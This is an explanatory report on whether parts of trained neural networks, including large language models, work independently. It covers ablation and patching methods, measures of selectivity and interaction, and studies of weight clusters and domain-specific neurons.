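# Which parts of a trained neural network work independently of the rest

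## What independence means and how it is tested

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large language model, which predicts the next fragment of a text, has billions of weights, and training sets them all together. No step in the procedure reserves one region of the network for grammar and another for arithmetic.

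Some parts of a trained network may still end up working independently of the rest. In this report, a sub-network is any chosen part of a trained network, and a module is a sub-network that does one job and is largely independent of the rest. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how common modules are and which units to look for them in. This disagreement matters in practice because anyone who hopes to delete a dangerous skill from a model, or correct one stored fact, is assuming that one part can change without affecting the rest.

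"Independent" can refer to at least three properties, and a sub-network can have one but lack another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what networks consist of and how researchers take parts out of them.

### The parts of a network

The smallest working part is the neuron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns every negative number into zero). The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. In a feed-forward network, the numbers travel only from input to output.

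Most large language models are transformers, a kind of feed-forward network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its layers contain attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the relevance of the tokens before it and copies over a weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP block is a bank of neurons that transforms each token's vector separately. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are the coarse units of a transformer, called components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with between 234 and 1,188 components each, and with between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons inside the MLP blocks, so a search over neurons covers several hundred times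 as many units as a search over components.

What joins the components is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is a running sum. Each token's stream begins as the token's initial vector, and every component takes the current sum as input, computes something, and adds the result back. For layer $\ell$, with attention heads $h_\ell^1, h_\ell^2, \dots$, the arithmetic is

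$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell),$$

where $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives and $x_\ell$ the stream as it leaves.

Components only add to the sum, so a vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of it in layer 40 unless a component in between has added its negative. Every component takes the whole sum as input, so any component can affect every later one.

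Components that share the stream do not necessarily affect one another. The stream has many dimensions, and a single head typically works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to disjoint sets of directions and never interact, as Elhage and colleagues point out. But one MLP block usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, so a good deal of overlap seems unavoidable. Most transformers also rescale the stream to a standard size before each component reads it (a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out for simplicity), so a large contribution in one direction shrinks what later components receive in all the others. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether components interact, which has to be tested by experiments on the particular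 trained network.

### Ways of taking a part out

The standard experiment is ablation, in which researchers cancel a sub-network's contribution without changing the weights and see what the model can no longer do. There are several ways to cancel a contribution, and they can give different results.

Zero ablation is the bluntest method. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a gate multiplies each component's output by 1 or 0 before it joins the residual stream. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's contribution at every token. This also changes the input to every later component, so the damage includes both the loss of the component's direct effect on the final answer and the loss of whatever later components would have done with its output.

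Setting a head's output to zero, however, can remove more than the information it carries. A head might add nearly the same vector to the stream on every input, with small variations that carry the information. Later components learned their weights with that constant vector present, and zeroing the head removes it too. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many inputs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that the head then still writes a constant but carries no signal about the current input, which makes mean ablation the more conservative choice.

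Counterfactual ablation replaces a sub-network's value with the one it takes on another input. Researchers use all three methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats the main argument for counterfactual ablation, made by Chan and colleagues in 2022, that zeros and averages push a network into states that no real input produces. If performance then collapses, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the loss of something the task needs.

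Researchers usually call the counterfactual method activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts that handle the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the landmark matters. The two prompts share the same language and grammar, so patching the parts that deal with those has no effect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal the parts that track language.

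Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, which tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts an activation from the original run into a run on the altered prompt, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

These differences affect the results. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares patching a circuit with zeroing the same circuit on five instances, and finds that the effect sizes differ by between 0.224 and 0.852. The paper attributes the gaps to a difference between the two operations rather than an error in either, which seems right. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on a part for anything, while patching tests whether it depends on that part to distinguish two particular prompts.

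### Estimating many removals at once

Exact patching takes one run of the model per component and per prompt. For a thousand components and a thousand prompts that makes a million runs, and for individual neurons it is hopeless. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that much of the later work relies on. Write $M$ for the output score of interest, $a$ for a unit's activation on the original prompt and $a + \delta$ for its activation on the other prompt. The true effect of the patch and the estimate are

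$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score $M$ changes for very small changes in the activation $a$. One backward pass computes the gradients for all units at once. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights.

The estimate is linear, but the true response may curve. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term, which one further calculation can supply, and a smaller remainder. The worst errors come from saturation. An attention head that already gives almost all its weight to one token barely reacts to a small change, so its gradient is close to zero, but swapping in a quite different activation may redirect its attention entirely. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed components to saturation and corrects for it by recomputing the attention weights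 exactly. Another common remedy, which Li and Subramani use, is to average the gradient over several points on the line between the two inputs. The uncorrected estimate can be far off. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated and exact scores correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice the true effects. The errors may be concentrated in a few components, as in a GPT-2 test in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), where four components accounted for 80% of the error.

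Straight-line estimates also assume that units don't interact. The formula makes the estimate for patching two units together equal to the sum of their separate estimates, whatever the network actually does. A single backward pass can therefore suggest which parts matter, but it can't show whether any two of them depend on each other.

### Selectivity, sufficiency and insensitivity

A sub-network is selective if removing it harms its own function and leaves others intact. It is sufficient if it still performs its function when the rest of the network is ablated. It is insensitive if what it does, or what it contributes to the output, stays the same when other parts change. An ideal module would have all three properties. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes a network close to that ideal, in which the overall task needs every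 sub-task, exactly one group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and no group does anything else. Real networks meet these conditions only partly, if at all, so a sub-network can have some of the three properties without the others.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain patching with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the neuron does nothing else, removing it is perfectly selective, since the model loses only this completion. But the neuron is not sufficient for the completion, because "Nobel" doesn't reach it without the attention head.

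Denoising would still identify the neuron as sufficient. The activation that the researcher copies in comes from a run in which the head worked normally, so it already contains the head's result. Denoising shows that a certain value is enough to restore a behaviour, which is weaker than showing that the sub-network could have produced the value alone.

In the reverse case, two sub-networks are each sufficient to work out the answer to a task. Removing either one does no harm, so neither is selective, and a researcher who only removes parts one by one will conclude that neither does anything. If the task needs both, removing either destroys the behaviour, but neither is sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements OR and AND gates and note that both occur in real transformers, the first as redundant backup heads and the second as heads that depend on an earlier head's output.

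Insensitivity is distinct from both selectivity and sufficiency. A first-layer neuron that detects question marks takes its input directly from the text, so no other neuron can alter its activity. But if half of the model's abilities depend on spotting questions, the neuron is very unselective. In another example, one sub-network adds four points to the right answer's score, and a later one halves whatever it receives. The earlier sub-network may be selective, and it may well be sufficient, because the right answer wins with either two points or four. But removing the later sub-network doubles the earlier one's contribution to the output, from two points to four.

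In that last case, a feed-forward network's structure makes it important to distinguish a component's activity from its effect on the output. The activity of a component in layer 3 depends only on the input and on earlier components, so changing layer 10 can't affect it during the same run. (When a model writes text, later layers do affect which token comes next, and that token is part of the input to the next run.) The architecture therefore guarantees that a component's activity is insensitive to later parts. It doesn't guarantee this for the component's effect on the output, which depends on how later components use its contribution and on what else is in the stream when they read it.

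GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A circuit is a small sub-network like this one that researchers have identified as causally responsible for one behaviour. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each head in both directions over 1,000 pairs of prompts and recorded the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities.

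For one head in layer 9, putting its normal activation into a run on a prompt with unrelated names raised the difference by 2.575. The reverse swap, putting its activation from the other prompt into the normal run, lowered the difference by only 0.294. Both experiments swap the same two activations, so the almost ninefold gap in the head's effect comes from the state of the rest of the model.

### Putting selectivity into numbers

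Li and Subramani start from the accuracy that a model loses on task A when they ablate the circuit for task B:

$$D_A(S_B) = \mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing) - \mathrm{acc}_A(S_B).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing)$ is accuracy on A with nothing removed, and $\mathrm{acc}_A(S_B)$ is accuracy on A with B's circuit removed. If A's circuit is selective for A, $D_A(S_A)$ is large and removing that circuit has little effect on other tasks. Li and Subramani also compare the effects of removing different circuits on the same task. Their specificity gap is $D_A(S_A)$ minus the average of $D_A(S_B)$ over all other tasks B. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy on A about as much, on average, as removing A's own.

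These numbers need a control, since removing enough components from anywhere in a network will degrade it. Li and Subramani also remove a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and attribute to the circuit only the damage beyond what the random set causes. Hod and colleagues compare each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The intact model's performance on each task also needs checking. If it is already at chance on task B, no removal can make it much worse, and every sub-network will seem unnecessary for B.

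Tasks also differ in how easily damage disrupts them. If removing a sub-network ruins long division but leaves spelling intact, the sub-network may be specific to division, or it may equally be a general resource that spelling depends on less. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and addressed it by looking for double dissociations, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another region impairs B and spares A. For example, some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and researchers have also reported a person who could no longer recognise objects but recognised faces normally. The second pattern should not occur if faces are simply harder to recognise.

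Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn the idea into a single number. Let $\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}$ and $\Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}$ be the accuracy that each task loses when its own sub-network goes, and $\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}$ and $\Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}$ the collateral loss that each suffers when the other sub-network goes. Their double dissociation index is

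$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\; 0\right).$$

The index subtracts the larger of the two side effects from the weaker of the two intended effects, so one strong dissociation cannot make up for a weak one. It approaches 1 for a perfect separation and is 0 whenever the larger side effect is at least as large as the weaker intended effect.

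### Interaction

Selectivity and double dissociation both come from removing one sub-network at a time, and neither shows what happens when two go together. Write $D(S)$ for the harm from removing sub-network $S$, on whatever scale the experiment uses, and $D(S \cup T)$ for the harm from removing $S$ and $T$ together. Their interaction is

$$I(S,T) = D(S \cup T) - D(S) - D(T).$$

An invented example shows what measuring the interaction adds. Removing $S$ lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points on task A and 2 on task B. Removing $T$ lowers it by 3 points on A and 28 on B. This looks like clean separation, with a double dissociation index of 28 − 3 = 25 points, or 0.25. Suppose removing both lowers accuracy on A by 50 points. If the two were independent with respect to A, the loss would be 33 points. The interaction is therefore 50 − 30 − 3 = 17 points.

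Removing $T$ lowers the score on task A by 3 points when $S$ is present and by 20 points when $S$ is gone. $T$ may contain a backup that partly compensates for the loss of $S$, which is known as self-repair. Or both may contribute to A all along, and the intact model may have more capacity than A needs. The 17-point difference fits either explanation, but it rules out the simple conclusion from removing $S$ and $T$ separately, that $T$ has almost nothing to do with A.

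A positive interaction means that each sub-network matters more when the other is absent, as with backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a case from the IOI task: removing eleven related heads together lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the drops from removing each head alone summed to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the harms roughly added up. A negative interaction means that each sub-network matters less when the other is absent, as expected when one supplies the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative values, from −0.004 to −0.503 logits, for all 36 pairings of a head that helps detect the repeated name with a head that uses that information.

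Their largest example concerns the whole IOI circuit. Ablating its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating every head in the model lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, which gives an interaction of about −2.5. The other heads evidently help while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

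Parts can interact even though the stream only adds their contributions, because later components respond nonlinearly to the sum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a version of this for a single component $M$ and everything that bypasses it. If patching changes the component's output by $\delta_M$, and the change of prompt alters the bypassing material by $\delta_B$, their interaction is $\delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$, where $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the map from the stream to the output. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, and small if the two prompts hardly differ. In 99 of 129 small transformers whose weights a compiler had written from human-made programs, the interaction was zero to within 0.00001. Researchers test their methods on such compiled models, whose parts interact much less than those of trained models.

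Testing pairs is not enough when there are more than two sub-networks, because three can interact in a way that no pair reveals. The harm from removing $n$ sub-networks together is the sum of the $n$ single harms plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more, which gives $2^n - n - 1$ interaction terms. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Nobody measures every interaction, although one research programme, which looks for the separate parts in pieces of the weight matrices, does require that every combination of unneeded parts be removable.

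### The scale matters

Whether two harms add up depends on the units used to measure harm. In another invented example, a model chooses between two answers and favours the right one by 3 logits. $S$ and $T$ each add 2 logits to that margin, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. The contributions of $S$ and $T$ add in logits, but the harms measured in the same four runs may not add on other scales.

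| Scale | Intact | Without S | Without T | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 95% | 73% | 73% | 27% | 24 points |
| Loss (negative log probability) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The two sub-networks are independent when measured by logits but perfect backups for each other when measured by accuracy. Both measurements are correct. Accuracy changes only when the margin reverses, so removing one sub-network can shrink the margin without changing accuracy. The 17 points in the earlier example could have arisen this way.

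Loss, the quantity that training reduces, is also nonlinear, so the effects of removing two parts separately may not add up to the effect of removing both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied fifty learned features in each of several models and split each feature's contribution into two perpendicular pieces. For Pythia-6.9B, removing one piece raised the loss by a total of 0.686 and removing the other raised it by a total of 1.545, which add up to 2.231. Removing the whole contributions raised it by only 1.992.

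Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for exploratory work. Each component adds to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so a component's contribution changes it by about the same amount whatever the other components do. In contrast, they note, a change of 2 logits can shift a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. But when a model strongly favours the wrong answer, any damage that makes it less sure of everything will look like an improvement in the logit difference. Logits still seem better for testing whether two mechanisms are separate, while accuracy is better for measuring what a user of the damaged model would notice.

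Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps better outputs ranked above worse ones. If removing $T$ hurts performance when $S$ is present but helps when $S$ is absent, no such rescaling can make the two effects equal. The heads outside the IOI circuit show this reversal on average, which is stronger evidence of dependence than if removal hurt in both cases by different amounts.

### Degrees, and which inputs

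These measures all treat independence as a matter of degree. A collateral loss of 2 points indicates more independence than a loss of 10, and an interaction of 3 points indicates more than one of 17. No threshold determines when a sub-network counts as a module, so two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call it one.

Each of these numbers also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A model might have one sub-network for French and another for arithmetic that don't interact on French novels or English sums but interact strongly on sums in French. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a model behaves on prompts that weren't tested. The choice of the second prompt matters as much as the choice of the first. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts that distinguish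 the two politicians, but not whatever makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task twice, once by noising and once by denoising. The rankings would agree perfectly if the state of the rest of the model made no difference to the order. The correlation between them was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, it fell to 0.15.

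## The view that training produces separate modules unprompted

Training may lead a network to keep its functions apart even though nothing in the procedure rewards it for doing so. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. The model may have to parse the sentence, eliminate suspects by logic, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of this, the signals would interfere with one another. Learning would also be harder, because a weight change that improved the logic could make the guesses about motives worse. A network that happens to use different neurons for different computations should therefore make fewer errors, and training should push it to separate them further.

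One explanation for specialised regions in the brain is that they save energy, since only a few neurons need to be active at a time. A transformer doesn't save energy by keeping neurons inactive. If transformers have modules anyway, saving energy can't be the reason, and interference becomes a more plausible explanation for the brain's modules too.

### Clusters in the weights

Researchers first looked for such modules in small networks, using only the weights. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) used community detection, a technique that finds groups of friends in a social network from a record of who knows whom. They had to adapt it because neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other. Their version discards every weight below a threshold and groups neurons that connect to similar sets of neurons in the layers before and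 after.

To check the method, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three small unrelated networks with 15 inputs each, merged the data, and trained a single network with 45 inputs on it. The method correctly split the trained network into three independent ones. It still grouped the neurons almost correctly after they added up to seven bundles of connections between the three source networks. So training can find separate solutions when a task consists of separate problems, although the test favoured this result because training included a penalty that drives unneeded weights towards zero. On data of this kind, networks with clearer communities also tended to make smaller errors on new examples (a correlation of −0.58 in one setting), but the correlation was −0.03 on real statistics about Japanese municipalities.

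In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Hod and colleagues looked for clusters in networks whose task has no obvious parts. They trained small networks to classify images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Late in training they pruned the networks, setting weights to zero in stages until 90% were zero.

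They then treated each network as a graph in which neurons are points and weights are links. A link's strength is the absolute value of the weight, so a strongly inhibiting connection counts as much as a strongly exciting one. For any division of the neurons into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the normalised cut measures how much link strength crosses the boundaries:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

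The numerator is the total strength of the links from cluster $X_i$ to neurons outside it. The denominator adds up the strengths of all the links at each neuron in the cluster, so it counts links inside the cluster twice, once from each end. Suppose the links between two clusters have a total strength of 20, the links inside the first total 40, and those inside the second total 15. The first fraction is 20/(80 + 20) = 0.2, the second is 20/(30 + 20) = 0.4, and the normalised cut is 0.6. Dividing this by the number of clusters gives 0.3, which means that on average 30% of a cluster's link strength leads out of it. The denominator also prevents a single weakly connected neuron from getting a low score as its own cluster, because all of its links lead outside and its fraction is therefore 1.

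A thousand neurons can be divided into groups in too many ways to check them all, so Filan, Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method assigns each neuron a position so that strongly linked neurons lie close together, then groups neurons by position.

A network might have a low normalised cut just because it has a few strong weights and many zeros. To rule this out, they shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 320 times. A trained network with a lower normalised cut than all 320 shuffled versions is more clustered than about 99.7% of random networks with the same weights. The table shows their results for four clusters, converted to the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads out of it. Dropout, in the second column, switches off random neurons at each training step.

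| Dataset | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Leading out, trained | Leading out, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

The effect is reliable in most rows but small in all of them. Even in the most clustered networks, 43% of the average cluster's link strength goes to neurons outside the cluster, and Filan, Hod and colleagues call the networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. They were surprised that dropout sharpened the clusters, since a neuron whose inputs may vanish at any moment should spread its reliance over many others, which ought to blur them.

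The clustering does seem to come from learning. Networks that trained on random noise with random labels, and never learned the labels, were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When the set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks that memorised it were more clustered than all their shuffled versions, and about as clustered as the networks trained on images of clothes without dropout. This second result weakens the case for treating the clusters as modules, because random labels on random noise contain no sub-tasks to divide up. Clusters can therefore form without any division of labour that a person would recognise.

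In a follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues tested whether division of labour adds to the effect. They put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that processing each half separately would help. Relative to their shuffles, these networks were more clustered than networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it, but in absolute terms they were not. Filan and colleagues also examined six well-known image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found them more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, were mixed, and pruning didn't make the smallest ones more clustered than their shuffles.

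### Whether the clusters have different jobs

A cluster of strongly connected neurons need not have a specific function. Hod and colleagues tested this by removing the part of a cluster that lay in a single layer and comparing the damage with that from removing a matched random group. Unusually many clusters were important by this standard, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, removing a cluster reduced accuracy roughly 1.5 times as much as removing a random group. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group.

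If a cluster were responsible for, say, recognising dogs, removing it should hurt performance on some classes of image far more than others. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the worst-hit class and the least-hit one. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the average gap was smaller for clusters than for random groups, so the clusters evidently don't specialise by class.

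The clusters did better on a test of visual features. Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible, reasoning that neurons with related functions should respond to the same image. In the ImageNet networks, clusters based on weights responded about 9% to 22% more strongly than random groups. Clusters based on correlated activity sometimes responded twice as strongly, though neurons that are often active together are bound to have an advantage in this test.

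Filan, Hod and colleagues also removed clusters in pairs from one network, which is the most direct test of independence. If removing both $X$ and $Y$ harms performance no more than removing $X$ alone (a negative interaction, as defined in the previous section), they infer that one passes its information to the other. Several of the links they inferred were between parts of the same cluster in different layers, as expected if the clusters are real units.

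A more direct approach starts with a function and looks for the weights that perform it. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick trained vision and language models on tasks that combine two simpler judgements, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether two shapes touch. They then froze the weights and trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the rest, so that the remaining weights could make just one of the two judgements. When they deleted the weights the mask had kept from the full model, in many cases the model lost that judgement and kept the other.

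The final step, deleting the weights that the mask search selected, is essential because such a search can create a function as well as find one. Other researchers had shown that even networks with random weights contain sub-networks that classify images well. If the search had assembled the judgement from unrelated weights, there would be no reason to expect that deleting them would damage that judgement in particular. Deleting them did, so Lepori and colleagues have evidence for both sufficiency and selectivity, although only in models trained on narrow tasks with two known components.

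### Four domains in large language models

Han and colleagues looked for modules in models that do thousands of things. They tested six language models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks by the brain network that neuroscientists associate with each kind of thinking:

- eight language tasks, such as grammatical agreement and the plurals of made-up words
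- twenty formal reasoning tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code
- nine physical reasoning tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks
- nine social reasoning tasks, such as what someone feels or wants

Many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so the sorting is itself partly a hypothesis.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching at the last token of the prompt to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between the sets for every pair of tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

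The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two in different domains. In each of the six models, same-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as cross-domain overlap. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

To test whether these neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another, replacing the neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. They never tested a task with its own neurons, which would have made the first figure larger. An answer counted as correct only if the model got both prompts in a pair right, so chance is 25%. The intact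 models averaged between 81% and 85% in each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most clearly separated of the four domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The overall average is weighted toward formal reasoning, because 20 of the 46 tasks are formal and they make up about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. Some of these tasks are near duplicates, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average loss within a domain from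 26 points to 19, which is still eight times the loss across domains.

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, and neurons that respond only to those words could produce the same pattern. Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from the text of the prompts instead, using four measures of similarity. The best measure, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39 and simple vocabulary overlap scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap on the same index. When they predicted neuron overlap from text similarity and shared domain together, shared domain still made a difference with every measure. Its coefficient was much smaller with the sentence model (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so meaning seems to explain part of the pattern. The controls cover only the prompts, not the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks have numbers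 as answers, so a neuron that raises the score of a particular number could rank highly in many of them without doing any arithmetic.

The other control was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got 77% of the language pairs right but between 3% and 9% of the reasoning pairs, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but leaving out the language tasks reduced the ratio to 1.6, which was borderline statistically significant. So the same prompts and method found little structure among the three kinds of reasoning in a model that can't do them. This is good evidence that the method doesn't create the structure by itself. It is weaker evidence that modules appear along with ability, because ranking neurons by their contribution to the right answer means little in a model that rarely gives the right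 answer.

### How small an overlap of 3% is

An overlap of 3.0% sounds like near-total separation, but the right comparison is with chance. If two tasks each picked a fraction $p$ of the neurons at random, the expected overlap would be about

$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p},$$

which for $p = 0.001$ is 0.05%. The overlap across domains is therefore about 60 times what chance would produce, and the overlap within domains about 260 times. In numbers of neurons, two random sets would share one to three. Two tasks from different domains share roughly 75 to 150, and two tasks from the same domain roughly 300 to 580.

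Random selection from the whole network is too weak a baseline, because the important neurons for the three reasoning domains are mainly in the middle and later layers. If the important neurons for every task were drawn at random from the same third of the network, chance overlap would triple but stay far below 3%. It would reach 3% only if they were all drawn from a common pool of about 1.7% of the neurons. Such a pool may well exist, because every task ends with the model choosing an answer in a set format, and some neurons may help with that whatever the question. If so, the domains would share general-purpose neurons while keeping their reasoning separate. The overlap figures alone can't distinguish this from shared reasoning.

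Han and colleagues use the raw overlaps in all their statistics, so the published figures include all of this sharing. They rescale the overlaps so that each task's total is one, and leave out those below 5%, only in a diagram. The choice of 0.1% matters more, as they show by repeating the analysis with larger and smaller sets. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over six models, and the accuracy losses come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with the domains weighted equally.

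| Neurons per task | Overlap within | Overlap across | Chance | Accuracy lost within | Accuracy lost across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The sets become less separate as they grow. Han and colleagues point out that large sets drawn from a limited pool must overlap more, but chance accounts for only 2.6 of the 10.2 points in the last row. They also suggest that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons and that the rest are more widely shared. This explanation fits the numbers better. At 5%, removing the neurons for one domain lowers performance on the others by almost 17 points, which is more than the drop in a domain's own performance when its smallest set is removed. A model may therefore have a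 core of specialised neurons for each domain and a large group of shared ones, and how modular it looks depends on how many neurons the researcher includes in each set.

Overlap within a domain is also modest. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share only about 23% of their top neurons. This evidence suggests that language tasks use partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than one shared module.

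### What the removals establish

The accuracy losses are evidence of selectivity, and the evidence is very good for language. If the averages in the table hold for language and formal reasoning, the pair scores about 0.20 on the double dissociation index. The score is far from 1 because the damage is moderate, not because of side effects, which are below one point in both directions.

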